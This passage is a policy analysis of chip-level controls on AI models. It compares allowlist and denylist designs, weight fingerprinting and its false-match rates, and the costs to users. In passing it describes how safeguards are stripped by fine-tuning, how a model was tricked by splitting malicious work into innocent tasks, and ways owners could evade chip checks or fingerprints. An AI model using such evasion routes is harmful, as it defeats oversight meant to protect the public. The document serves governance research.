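*What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* suggests approving only the original version of a published model. It assumes that AI developers generally release models with reasonable safeguards, so a chip that refused altered copies would keep those safeguards in place. The authority would need only the developer's signature and a hash, which publishers such as Nvidia and IBM already supply. Because the rule would also block harmless fine-tuning, the proposal would apply it only to the most powerful models.

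The rule's protection depends on the developers' safeguards, and some developers publish models without any safety training. The authority would also have to decide who counts as a developer, or a criminal group could remove a model's safeguards, release the copy under a new name and call it an original. Even good safeguards can fail on an unaltered model. The same proposal cites the first reported cyber-espionage campaign run with AI, which Anthropic detected by monitoring how people used its model. The attackers had deceived the model by splitting the malicious work into innocent-looking tasks. Nobody would monitor an open model on a private GPU, so a chip that enforced the original-release rule would have let such an attack proceed.

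Kramer's Verified Open Weights scheme, summarised on his blog andrekramermsc, would approve any model whose weights are public. Advanced chips would hash weights before running them and refuse any unpublished ones. To continue training a model, a developer would have to publish the changes and get several parties, perhaps three, to verify the work. Kramer is mainly worried that a company or government could use secret AI to take power, so he wants outsiders to be able to inspect every advanced model.

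Critics commenting on Kramer's post asked about the risk from publicly available weights, and one argued that closed models are generally safer because companies monitor their use. Kramer replied that the scheme could be used alongside other safeguards, and that "publicly accessible" need not mean equally accessible to everyone. He also suggested starting with a more modest check that an open model is the one its developer published.

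| Rule | What the authority must establish | A published copy without its safety training | A company's secret model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed evaluation | Tests found no dangerous ability | Runs only if the tests miss the danger | Runs if it passes |
| Original release | The weights match the developer's release | Does not run | Unclear, as the proposal concerns published models |
| Public disclosure | Anyone can obtain the weights | Runs | Does not run |

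Public disclosure is the easiest rule to administer, since software could hash each published file and issue a licence automatically. It would not prevent the misuse of open models, because a criminal could upload a stripped copy and then run it. The original-release rule blocks that copy without anyone having to assess its abilities, but it leaves the developer to judge the original. An authority that also wanted to stop dangerous originals would still have to test them, and the tests cannot show that a model is harmless.

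## How would a chip that refuses banned models work?

A denylist chip depends on a registry of banned models. No developer applies for a ban, so the authority has to write each entry itself. Scher mentions a blocklist but does not design one, so any detailed account has to be inferred from how manufacturers already deliver signed updates.

### From a ban to a refusal

Suppose testers find that an open model with 70 billion weights can plan serious cyberattacks, and the authority decides to ban it. The developer has published one version with 16-bit weights and another with 4-bit weights. The authority's staff download both, compute a root hash for each, and extract a fingerprint, which is a measure of similarity meant to keep working after changes that alter the hash. They put the hashes and the fingerprint in a registry entry, along with the similarity score above which a chip should refuse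 a model.

The staff then raise the registry's version number from 41 to 42 and sign the whole file. If they signed each entry separately, an owner could delete the new entry and the remaining signatures would still be valid. Owners receive the file with an ordinary driver or firmware update, and the chip's firmware verifies the signature with the authority's public key.

At 32 bytes each, 200,000 hashes take up 6.4 MB, less than 0.005% of the memory on an H200. The file can be stored on the host computer's disk, because firmware that verifies the signature each time it reads the file will detect any change. The firmware must also refuse to load models when the file is missing, or an owner could avoid the check by deleting the file.

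When someone loads the banned model, the firmware hashes the weights in memory and looks for the result in the registry. Searching a sorted list of 200,000 hashes takes at most 18 comparisons, since each one halves the remaining list. The firmware finds the hash, erases the weights and returns an error. The error could include the entry's number so the owner can find out which ban applied and challenge it.

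### Old registries and offline chips

The signature on version 41 remains valid after the authority publishes version 42, so an owner who wanted to run a model that version 42 bans could reinstall version 41, and the chip would accept it. To prevent this, the chip has to record the highest version number it has received and reject anything lower. The record must be in memory that the owner cannot rewrite, which is the same scarce memory that limits the use of licences. If a chip has 100 spare bits and each new version permanently uses one, weekly updates would use them up in just under two years and monthly updates in just over eight.

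The manufacturer could instead put the registry inside the firmware. The H100 already appears to prevent reinstalling older firmware, so the same protection would cover the registry. However, each ban would have to wait for a new firmware release.

A chip that never goes online keeps the registry it already has. It still refuses the models listed in that version but runs any model banned later.

The authority could limit the gap by giving each registry an expiry date, after which the chip would load no models until its owner installed a newer one. The registry is not secret, so a laboratory without an internet connection could load the file from a memory stick. But an offline chip cannot rely on the host computer's clock, so it would have to count its own running time. A limit of 90 days would mean 2,160 hours of use, which a chip that ran for one hour a day would take almost six years to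 reach.

### What an exact hash misses

An exact hash almost never causes a false refusal. Suppose governed chips load ten million models a day and compare each with 200,000 hashes, which makes 2 × 10¹² comparisons a day. Two different files have only about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of sharing a 256-bit hash, so the chips would falsely refuse a model less than once in 10⁶⁴ days.

However, if someone fine-tunes the banned model or quantises it with different settings, the hash changes and the chip runs the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. The authority could add the hash of each published copy as its staff find it, but it would not see the copies that people make but don't publish.

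### How one fingerprint works

To recognise altered copies, the chip has to measure how similar one model is to another. *SoK*, a 2025 survey of the field by Shao, Li and colleagues, counts a model as derived from another if it inherits a substantial part of the other's learned weights. Researchers developed fingerprints mainly to expose plagiarism, where an auditor already suspects a particular model and can take time over the comparison. A chip, by contrast, would have to compare every model it loaded with every entry in the registry.

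*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the most accurate methods, which compares two models' weights without running either model. The method uses three kinds of matrix found in most language models. The embedding matrix has a row for each token and a column for each of the model's internal dimensions. Each layer has a query matrix and a key matrix, which together determine how strongly tokens influence one another.

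Comparing these matrices number by number would be unreliable, because someone can reorder, rescale or rotate the numbers, or flip their signs, without changing the model's answers. AWM therefore works in stages:

1. It takes the tokens that both models know and compares each column of one embedding matrix with each column of the other. It then finds the pairing of columns with the greatest total similarity, which shows how to undo any reordering or sign changes.
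2. It applies the same correction to the query and key matrices of one model and compares them with those of the other, layer by layer. If the models have different numbers of layers, it first finds the best pairing of layers.
3. It averages the results into a single score.

The comparison in the second stage uses a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let *X* be a matrix from one model and *Y* the corresponding matrix from the other, arranged so that each has *m* rows, one for each internal dimension. The product *G* = *XX*ᵀ is a table showing how similar each row of *X* is to every other row, and *G*′ = *YY*ᵀ is the same table for *Y*. CKA measures how well the two tables agree:

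CKA = HSIC(*G*, *G*′) / √( HSIC(*G*, *G*) · HSIC(*G*′, *G*′) ),

where HSIC(*G*, *G*′) = tr(*GHG*′*H*) / (*m* − 1)². Here *H* is a matrix that subtracts averages, and tr adds up the numbers on the diagonal. If someone has rotated *X* by a matrix *U*, the table becomes *XUU*ᵀ*X*ᵀ, which is still *XX*ᵀ because *UU*ᵀ cancels out. If someone has rescaled *X*, the scale factor appears above and below the line and cancels too.

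The basic formula is badly biased when the matrices have many more columns than rows. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, applied it to two unrelated sets of random numbers with 200 rows and 8,192 columns, and it gave a similarity of 0.976. A corrected formula gave 0.001. AWM uses a corrected version. With *s*_Q and *s*_K as the results for the query and key matrices of one layer, its final score over *L* layers is

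score = Σ ( |*s*_Q| + |*s*_K| ) / 2*L*.

### How well fingerprints survive changes

Zeng and colleagues tested AWM on 60 pairs of a base model and a derivative, and on 90 pairs of unrelated models. The derivatives covered six kinds of change: fine-tuning, long further training, reinforcement learning, extension to images or sound, pruning (removing parts of the model), and conversion into a "mixture of experts" with several alternative versions of some layers. No unrelated pair scored above 1.5%, while fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 scored at least 96%. When the threshold was set so that at most 1% of unrelated pairs matched, AWM recognised all 60 derivatives. HuRef, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, recognised 87%, and another, REEF, recognised 30%.

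The choice of threshold matters even for AWM. The published statistics imply a score of about 38% for a Qwen model further trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, and only about 4% for a one-billion-weight model derived from Llama 3. A chip that refused models scoring above 50% would miss about five of the 60 derivatives. A threshold of 2% would catch them all, but is only half a percentage point above the score of the highest-scoring unrelated pair.

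Those tests did not include quantisation, merging (combining the weights of several models) or distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Tang and colleagues included all three when they tested six other methods on 56 models from seven families. They tested each method on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs, except PCS, which had fewer pairs because it cannot compare quantised models. Every method used a threshold of 0.5.

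| Method | What it examines | Related pairs recognised | Unrelated pairs wrongly matched | Storage for a 7-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | The weights themselves | 91.7% | 0% | 28 GB |
| ICS (used in HuRef) | Combinations of weights that survive reordering | 93.9% | 0% | 400 MB |
| REEF | Internal state at one layer, on 200 texts | 100% | 100% | 3.3 MB |
| CREF | Internal responses to ten sets of concepts | 100% | 97.9% | 8 KB |
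| AttnDiff | Changes in attention between paired texts | 100% | 71.4% | 0.7 MB |
| TrFP | How each layer changes the internal state, on 200 texts | 100% | 0% | 77 KB |

TrFP is the researchers' own method, so its perfect result needs independent confirmation. A better threshold alone would not fix REEF. Even after Tang and colleagues corrected the bias in its formula, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.685 against an unrelated model and 0.674 against its own instruction-tuned version. Any threshold low enough to match the instruction-tuned version would also match the unrelated model. Models trained on similar data seem to develop similar internal states, whoever trained them.

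The methods that compare weights directly made few false matches but missed heavily altered copies. ICS scored below 0.02 for two Llama 2 derivatives further trained on at least 500 billion tokens, and 0.007 for a quantised copy of OLMo 2. TrFP scored above 0.99 on the same two derivatives and between 0.83 and 0.92 on three quantised models.

Merging reduced TrFP's score to about 0.8 for each of three models merged into a Japanese model, still well above the threshold. But all three descend from Mistral 7B, so the merged model may have matched them through their common ancestor. Merging a banned model with an unrelated one would be a harder test.

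The evidence on distillation is weaker still. Tang and colleagues pooled distilled models with other derivatives, and TrFP recognised them all. But their definition of a derivative, a modified copy of its source, excludes a new model trained from scratch on a banned model's answers. AWM would not detect such a model, because it inherits none of the banned model's weights. Shao and colleagues' benchmark of 149 models covers 13 kinds of change, including distillation.

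Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *SeedPrints* that most tests check for a model's ancestry after fine-tuning, when it is considerably easier to detect, and may give a false sense of safety.

Some developers embed an identifying mark in a model before releasing it. *KinGuard* (2026), which describes one method, reports that its mark survived merging almost perfectly, while fine-tuning completely erased an older mark called Chain&Hash. The mark in *FPEdit* (2025), another method, survived quantisation but weakened as the share of an unmarked model in a merger grew. Neither method would help identify models already published without a mark, and the developer of a model that might be banned has little reason to add one.

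### What a chip could afford to run

Fingerprinting methods also differ in the access they need. AWM, PCS and ICS read only the stored weights. REEF and TrFP need the model's internal states while it processes test texts. Other methods only send the model prompts and compare its outputs, although *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) notes that some of them need the original model's weights to prepare the prompts. A governed chip could in principle run any of these methods, because it holds the weights and performs the computation, but it would be limited by time and storage.

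AWM takes up to 30 seconds to compare two models on an Nvidia 3090, a consumer GPU from 2020. At that speed, comparing a model with 1,000 registry entries one after another would take more than eight hours. Each entry would also have to include the banned model's embedding, query and key matrices. For Llama 2 7B, these contain about 1.2 billion numbers, or 2.4 GB at two bytes each, so 1,000 entries of that size would take up 2.4 TB.

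TrFP takes much less computation. If each of its 200 texts contained 50 tokens, a 70-billion-weight model would need about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations to process them, which would take 14 seconds on a chip that performed 100 trillion operations a second. The chip would do this once per load, then compare the result with the stored fingerprints. Even for models with about a trillion weights, a fingerprint takes up less than 0.3 MB, so 1,000 would fit into 300 MB.

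TrFP would be difficult to use on chips because its test texts have to remain secret. When Tang and colleagues trained a model to evade the method, its similarity fell towards −1 on texts the attacker knew but stayed above the threshold on the private texts. Every governed chip would need a copy of the private texts, and anyone who extracted them from one chip could publish them.

A static method that needs less computation could narrow the search before the chip runs AWM to make the final decision. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) reduces each weight matrix to one number, the square root of the sum of its squared weights, and compares how these numbers vary from layer to layer. Llama 2 7B has 224 such numbers, which fit into less than a kilobyte. The chip could compute them in a single pass over the weights, perhaps while hashing. If this reduced 1,000 entries to ten candidates,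 AWM would need five minutes instead of eight hours.

The chip could not safely rely on the short method for the final decision, because that method also finds similarities between models of different sizes from the same series. Chen, Shang and Liu wanted to detect that relationship, and they criticise AWM for scoring such pairs as low as unrelated ones. For a denylist, AWM's low scores are preferable, since a ban on a 70-billion-weight model should not stop people from using a harmless three-billion-weight model from the same series.

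These fingerprinting methods all assume that the chip can identify each array. AWM must locate the query matrices and TrFP the boundaries of each layer, but an uncooperative owner could leave both unlabeled. An exact hash requires only the locations where the weights start and end. A chip could therefore check exact hashes on every load, whereas fingerprints would probably work only with software that truthfully declared a model's structure.

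### Counting false refusals

A tiny error rate can cause many false refusals because the chip compares each model with every entry. Suppose a fingerprint wrongly matches two unrelated models once in a million comparisons. With 1,000 entries in the registry and ten million permitted loads a day, the expected number of false refusals is

10,000,000 × 1,000 × 0.000001 = 10,000 a day.

That is one load in every 1,000. To cut the total to one a day, the method could make only one error in ten billion comparisons.

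No published test comes close to showing even a one-in-a-million false-match rate. TrFP made no false matches in 672 unrelated pairs, but by the rule of three (95% confidence), its true rate could still be as high as 3/672, or about 0.45%. At that rate, roughly 99% of permitted loads would falsely match at least one of 1,000 entries. Demonstrating a rate below one in a million would take about three million unrelated pairs without an error, which would require almost 2,500 independently trained models. This estimate is optimistic, because pairs that share a model are not independent evidence.

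False refusals would cluster on particular models, because comparing the same two models gives the same score every time. 10,000 false refusals might all come from one popular model that happened to resemble a banned one. The authority could look for such clashes before issuing an update and exempt the affected models by their exact hashes. It could not do this for a company's private model, whose owner would discover the problem only when the chip refused to run it.

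Fingerprints also cause false refusals when they work as intended, because a model and its fine-tuned versions can have nearly identical fingerprints. TrFP gave Llama 2 7B and Vicuna, a chatbot made from it, a similarity score of 0.9998. If someone published a copy of a permitted model with its safeguards removed, and the authority added that copy's fingerprint to the registry, chips would also refuse the original and everyone else's fine-tuned versions of it. The authority would therefore have to ban the copy by its exact hash and use fingerprints only to ban whole families of models.

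### Testing whether two models behave alike

The authority might prefer to ban a behaviour, so that chips would refuse anything that acted like the banned model, whatever its weights. No general procedure can do this for arbitrary programs. If a tester could always determine whether two programs produce the same output for every input, it could also determine whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. To check whether a program *R* finishes, the tester would compare *P*, which runs *R* to the end and then prints "yes", with *Q*, which prints "yes" immediately. *P* and *Q* behave alike exactly when *R* finishes.

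A single pass through a language model performs a fixed number of steps on an input of limited length, so it always finishes, and a tester could in principle compare two models on every possible input. But with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ inputs of 100 tokens each, far too many to test. Turing's result applies once the model is part of a larger program that can run indefinitely, such as an agent that writes and executes its own code.

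Neither obstacle prevents a chip from recognising copies. AWM can calculate in seconds whether two models share weights, and it can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. Identical behaviour would be a poor test for a denylist anyway, because a fine-tuned copy of a banned model answers some questions differently and the authority would still want chips to refuse it. But the authority could not promise that chips would refuse every model with the same dangerous ability as a banned one, because another developer could train such a model from scratch.

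## Which published open models would each design stop?

Either design would arrive after people had already published millions of models. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than two million public models on its site in 2025, after the number nearly doubled. Many are derivatives of a few families, the largest of which is Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

### What people have already published

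In August 2026 Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models, in a report quoted by Constellation Research. Developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of that year. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that it had released more than 460 open Qwen models and that others had made over 300,000 derivatives from them. This count may be higher because it includes models hosted elsewhere. According to National Law Review, Qwen is the base of roughly 40% of new derivatives on Hugging Face.

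Many people never use the original developer's file. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) describes a fast-growing group of organisations that quantise, fine-tune and repackage the major models for others. One of them, Unsloth, is the third-largest source of derivatives in Hugging Face's count.

The strongest open models now come mainly from China. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates models, tested GLM-5.2 after its release in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and about as capable at cyberattacks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building a working exploit.

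Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a month later, is stronger at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it scored 32% on a test of exploiting known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The evaluators also had both models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 step 11, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders.

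An authority worried about cyberattacks would therefore have a short list of original models to consider and a very long list of derivatives.

### Seven models and two lists

This section assumes that the denylist authority has banned one open model and put its hashes and fingerprint in the registry, that the allowlist authority has approved only models it has reviewed, and that the check works as designed. Nobody has built either chip, so the results below are inferences from the designs.

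| Model that someone loads | Allowlist chip | Denylist chip |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of the banned release | Refuses | Refuses |
| A quantised copy of the banned release | Refuses | Refuses if the registry has that copy's hash or the fingerprint matches |
| A fine-tune with its safety training removed | Refuses | Refuses if the original is banned and the fingerprint matches; otherwise runs until the authority lists the copy |
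| A merged or distilled successor to the banned release | Refuses | May refuse a merged model; probably runs a distilled one |
| A stolen closed model | Refuses, except on chips that the developer's licence covers | Runs, unless the developer registered the model before the theft |
| A new model that nobody has assessed | Refuses | Runs |
| A harmless old model that nobody has submitted | Refuses | Runs |

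Either list binds only governed chips, so anyone with an ordinary GPU that has enough memory could run all seven.

The allowlist chip gives nearly the same result in every row because it blocks any file without a valid licence, regardless of where the model came from. The denylist chip has to match each file to a banned model, and the match gets weaker as the file changes.

Quantised copies are the easiest altered files to anticipate in a denylist, because developers often publish their own. Tencent released official quantised versions of its Hy3 model within eleven days, according to a release log from Hugging Face (2026). The authority could hash these as they appeared, but it would also have to choose carefully which copies to test. CAISI ran the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seems to serve that version to users, and it checked that quantisation had not noticeably reduced the model's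 performance. A registry containing only the hash of the file CAISI tested would have missed the 16-bit original. The chip would need a fingerprint to recognise copies that users quantise themselves.

A fine-tune with its safeguards removed is harder to stop because the original model may be permitted. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, so a denylist authority should judge the model by what a copy without them could do. CAISI did not test such copies of GLM-5.2. If a copy without safeguards would be too dangerous, the authority would have to ban the whole model family, including the harmless models.

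A fingerprint may still recognise a merged model but would probably miss a distilled one. Competitors can distil closed models too. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that Chinese companies were distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale. Even if an American developer registered its model, a chip with a denylist would still run a model that a competitor had trained on the original's answers.

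An allowlist has the clearest advantage when a model is stolen. The developer's licence would list the chips in its own data centres, so the thief's governed chips would not run the file. Under a denylist, the developer would have to register the model in advance and obtain an exemption for its own chips. The thief could change the hash by quantising the weights, so the registry would also need a fingerprint. But an entry for AWM, the accurate method that compares weights directly, includes some of the model's matrices, and a developer trying to keep its weights secret would not want to send those to every governed chip.

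In the last two rows, each chip simply applies its default for unlisted models.

### The allowlist's first day

The allowlist results assume that the list starts almost empty. An authority could instead approve every existing model on the first day, except those it already wants to ban.

Approving models in bulk would take few resources. At the rate Spoczynski and Melara estimate for an ordinary processor, hashing two million models averaging 50 gigabytes each would take one processor 10,000 to 20,000 hours, or 100 processors four to eight days. Software could then issue the licences automatically.

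However, those licences would cover the thousands of published fine-tunes with their safeguards disabled, as well as the original GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 unless the authority had singled them out. For models published before the cut-off date, the allowlist would work like a denylist of exact hashes. It would otherwise stop only models that appeared later, including new derivatives of old models.

Old models can still do serious harm. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Those models would score very poorly on a test of hacking or scientific ability. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

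An allowlist built from a snapshot of Hugging Face would omit unpublished models, such as the software firm's model fine-tuned on its customers' letters. The authority could let firms register the hashes of private models before the cut-off date, but a criminal group could register a stripped model in the same way.

The alternative is to refuse every model until someone has reviewed it. This gives the full coverage shown in the table, but reviewers could not keep up. If they approved or rejected 1,000 models a week, reviewing two million would take about 38 years. At the rate of early 2026, developers would add 1,260 to 1,470 Qwen derivatives every week, so the backlog would grow even if nobody published any other models.

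Reviewing original releases first would be more practical. Alibaba's 460 Qwen models would take 46 weeks at ten a week, but the derivatives would still need separate licences. If the authority admitted any file whose fingerprint matched an approved original, it would let in the stripped copies too.

The standard for approval matters as much as the speed of review. An article in Just Security proposes that the US government define tests of a model's trustworthiness, covering weaknesses such as hidden backdoors and susceptibility to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Any model that passed would count as safe, whatever its origin, but the article says no Chinese model would currently come close to passing. If an allowlist used that standard and the article is right, governed chips would refuse to run any Qwen model, or any model built on one, from the first day.

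The authority could compromise by giving all existing models licences that expire after a year. It could review the most popular originals during that time and let the other licences lapse. Coverage would then be poor for a year and improve abruptly when the licences expired. Users would also find out then which of their models the authority had not reviewed.

### How long a denylist takes to catch up

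A denylist chip runs each new model until the authority has tested it, decided to ban it and delivered the new registry. GLM-5.2 gives an idea of how long the testing takes. Z.ai released the weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI's assessment is dated 8 July, 22 days after the release, and was published on 17 July, 31 days after the release, according to NIST (2026).

If the authority had banned GLM-5.2 on the day the assessment came out, denylist chips would have run it freely for 31 days. At the early 2026 rate, developers publish roughly 5,600 to 6,500 derivatives of Qwen in that time. Developers build on GLM-5.2 less often, but they would have had the same month to make modified copies whose hashes would not match the original's.

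The assessment was a technical report, and a ban would have needed a further decision. Governments can be slow to make or announce such decisions. The US Department of Homeland Security signed an order against DeepSeek's products on 24 July 2026 and published it on 20 October, 88 days later. In June, an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies it names, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). A registry of banned models could stall for the same reason even if its technical staff worked quickly.

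Testing can start before the weights are public. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. The British and American evaluators published their cyber results on 23 July, so an authority could have used them to decide on a ban before the weights were due. It would still have needed the weights to compute a hash or fingerprint, but software could have done that within hours of their release.

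The early test was less thorough, however, because it covered only cyber abilities and Moonshot's hosting limited the evaluators to a selection of tests. Clark (2026) notes in *Import AI 465* that the UK institute planned to test Kimi K3 on the same basis as other open models once the weights were out. A developer who publishes the weights on the first day, without a hosted preview, gives the authority no head start.

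A late entry in the registry is still useful. The chip checks a model each time the model is loaded, so a ban also blocks copies downloaded months earlier, provided their chips have received the update. Before the ban takes effect, an attacker can use the model without restriction, which may be enough time for a cyberattack but not for a year-long project.

### Bans in law during 2026

Governments are already restricting particular models by law, without any check on the chip. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, drawing on the *New York Times*, reports that in July 2026 the White House favoured bans on specific Chinese open models over a blanket ban, citing national security. This would in effect be a legal denylist, and much of the technology industry opposed it.

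The DeepSeek order that followed was narrower. It requires civilian federal agencies to remove the company's products and any outside tools built on its models, unless they obtain an exception, and it does not apply to private use. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, describes the outside tools as a major tracking challenge. A chip with a denylist has a similar problem with derivatives of the models on its list. China's commerce ministry demanded that Washington revoke the order, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026).

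The order names a company, so it also covers models that DeepSeek has not yet released. A chip could not apply such a rule directly, because weights do not reliably show who trained them. The authority would have to add each new DeepSeek model to the registry after it appeared.

No wider American ban seems to have followed. The administration later considered making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to a Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Reuters' sources said the aim was to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

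China has proposed limits on what its developers may send abroad. On 16 October 2026, two ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's export-control catalogue. The draft covers the core technology of large models that meet any one of several conditions, such as using at least 10²⁶ operations in training, having at least two trillion parameters (roughly, weights), or ranking among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). Such models would need an export licence. The draft would also prohibit exports of some tools for generating malicious code.

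China's draft export controls exclude technology that is already public through open release, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). The controls would therefore not restrict the open models already published when a chip's list takes effect. They might do little to restrict new ones either. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, an article in Chinese state media, says open releases will be licensed automatically as soon as the developer files.

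The consultation closed on 15 November, and the law firm still described the changes as a proposal on 3 December. One part has been in force since 16 October and requires exporters to register the listed technologies before sending them abroad. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) includes licences for foreign use of model weights among the transactions that require registration. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) warns that the scope of this duty is still unsettled.

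Chinese developers have meanwhile become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their newest models. They link these changes to the draft, though Z.ai had already done a security review before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. If more developers withhold their best weights, the models published up to 2026 will remain among the strongest downloadable models for longer. An allowlist that approved them all on its first day would then lose more of its protection.

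## What would each design cost ordinary users and researchers?

A strict allowlist would block more dangerous models than the other designs, but also more harmless ones. It would cause little trouble for people who run popular models as published and a great deal for people who make new ones. To compare the designs, suppose four users have only governed chips. The allowlist authority reviews each model before signing it, while the denylist authority has banned a few open models. Nobody has tried either design, so the descriptions below of each user's week are inferences from how the check would work.

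### Four users and an ordinary week

Someone who runs a chatbot at home would submit nothing under either design. If she downloads the 4-bit version of a popular open model and the publisher has a licence for that file, the allowlist chip runs it and she notices no difference. At the end of July 2026, Hugging Face had 2.96 million public model repositories, and 1.5% of them accounted for 99.2% of downloads, according to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. The authority could therefore cover nearly all downloads by approving about 44,000 repositories.

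Under an allowlist, users would have to wait for a newly released model to be reviewed before they could run it. Hobbyists who generate images would wait more often, because they rely on adapters. In a Hugging Face table, 37,779 of the 38,823 derivatives of Black Forest Labs models are adapters. A user with ten adapters can choose among 1,023 combinations, and approval of one combination does not cover the others. A chip with a denylist would run any of them immediately, provided the user kept the registry up to date.

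The software firm retrains its assistant every Monday on the previous week's letters to customers. Under an allowlist it would need 52 approvals a year, and if each took three weeks, the assistant would always be at least three weeks out of date. The firm would also have to give the assistant's weights to the authority. Language models can memorise parts of their training data, so the weights might reveal customers' names and complaints. Many firms choose open models to keep such data in-house. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, includes sensitive data analysis and regulated work among the legitimate professional uses of open models. Under a denylist the firm would submit nothing and could use each new version the same day, unless the original model was banned or the chip wrongly identified the new version as a banned one.

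A denylist would hardly affect university researchers training small language models from scratch, since their new models wouldn't be derived from any model on the registry. But an allowlist chip would stop the work at the first step.

The fourth user, a safety researcher, removes the safeguards from open models to find out what a criminal could do with them, and makes 20 altered copies in a week. Under an allowlist, she would have to submit all 20 to the authority, whose tests are designed to reject such copies. Under a denylist, she could study any model the authority had not banned, but the banned models are the ones whose dangers most need study. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), the former White House adviser Suresh Venkatasubramanian said that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". He was talking about possible legal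 restrictions, but a ban enforced by chips would have the same effect on him.

### Why training is the hardest case for an allowlist

Every step of training produces weights that nobody has signed. At step *t*, the chip runs the current weights *w*ₜ on some examples and measures the error. It then calculates *g*ₜ, which gives the direction in which changing the weights would increase the error fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way:

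*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − *η* *g*ₜ,

where *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. A licence for *w*ₜ does not cover *w*ₜ₊₁, which has a different hash.

Suppose the university group's model has 125 million weights, which take up 250 megabytes, and needs 100,000 training steps. Even if an automatic service took one second to sign the new version after each step, signing would add almost 28 hours to the run, and the group would have to send the service 25 terabytes of weights. One second would also be too short for the service to test the model.

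Exempting training from the check would create a loophole, because training runs the model on examples to measure its error, and that is the same computation as inference. An owner could load a banned model, call the job training, set the learning rate *η* to zero and read the answers.

The authority could instead sign the training program. The program would start from random numbers or approved weights and keep the changing weights locked in memory. It would release the finished model for review, and no governed chip would run the model before that review. The group could train without delay, but it could not question a half-trained model freely or use a training method the program did not support. Academic groups often train small models to try new methods. If the program let users question the model before review, someone could use the program to strip the safeguards from an approved model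 and then ask the model for help with an attack.

An exemption for small models would solve the problem for this group, but not for people who study large models. 华尔街见闻 reports that among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with fewer than one billion weights account for 83% of downloads.

### How many reviewers would an allowlist need?

The wait for approval depends on the number of reviewers. Assume that a reviewer needs eight hours per model to run automated tests and read the results. A reviewer working 1,600 hours a year could then handle 200 models. At 195 new Qwen derivatives a day, the middle of the range that Constellation Research quotes for early 2026, the authority would receive about 71,200 a year and need 356 reviewers for those alone.

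The total for all models is much larger. Public repositories on Hugging Face grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, an average of about 2,500 a day.

| Hours per model | Reviewers for new Qwen derivatives | Reviewers for all new public models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 570 |
| 8 | 356 | 4,560 |
| 40 | 1,780 | 22,800 |

Eight hours of review would be very little for a powerful model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that government, private and internal testers together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat that one model's safeguards. Two thousand hours would take one reviewer 15 months.

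Software could approve quantised copies of approved models, but this would save little of the work on Qwen, because only 7% of the 134,553 Qwen derivatives in the Hugging Face table are quantised copies. Another 70% are adapters and 21% are fine-tunes. The proportions vary between models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models, describes an IBM model with 18 derivatives, 13 of them quantised.

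The authority could also skip obscure models. About 86% of models on Hugging Face have been downloaded fewer than 200 times, and leaving out the same share of new Qwen derivatives would cut the reviewers needed from 356 to about 51. However, downloads would stop being a good measure of demand once governed chips were common, because few people would download a model their chip wouldn't run. The software firm's private model would have no public downloads.

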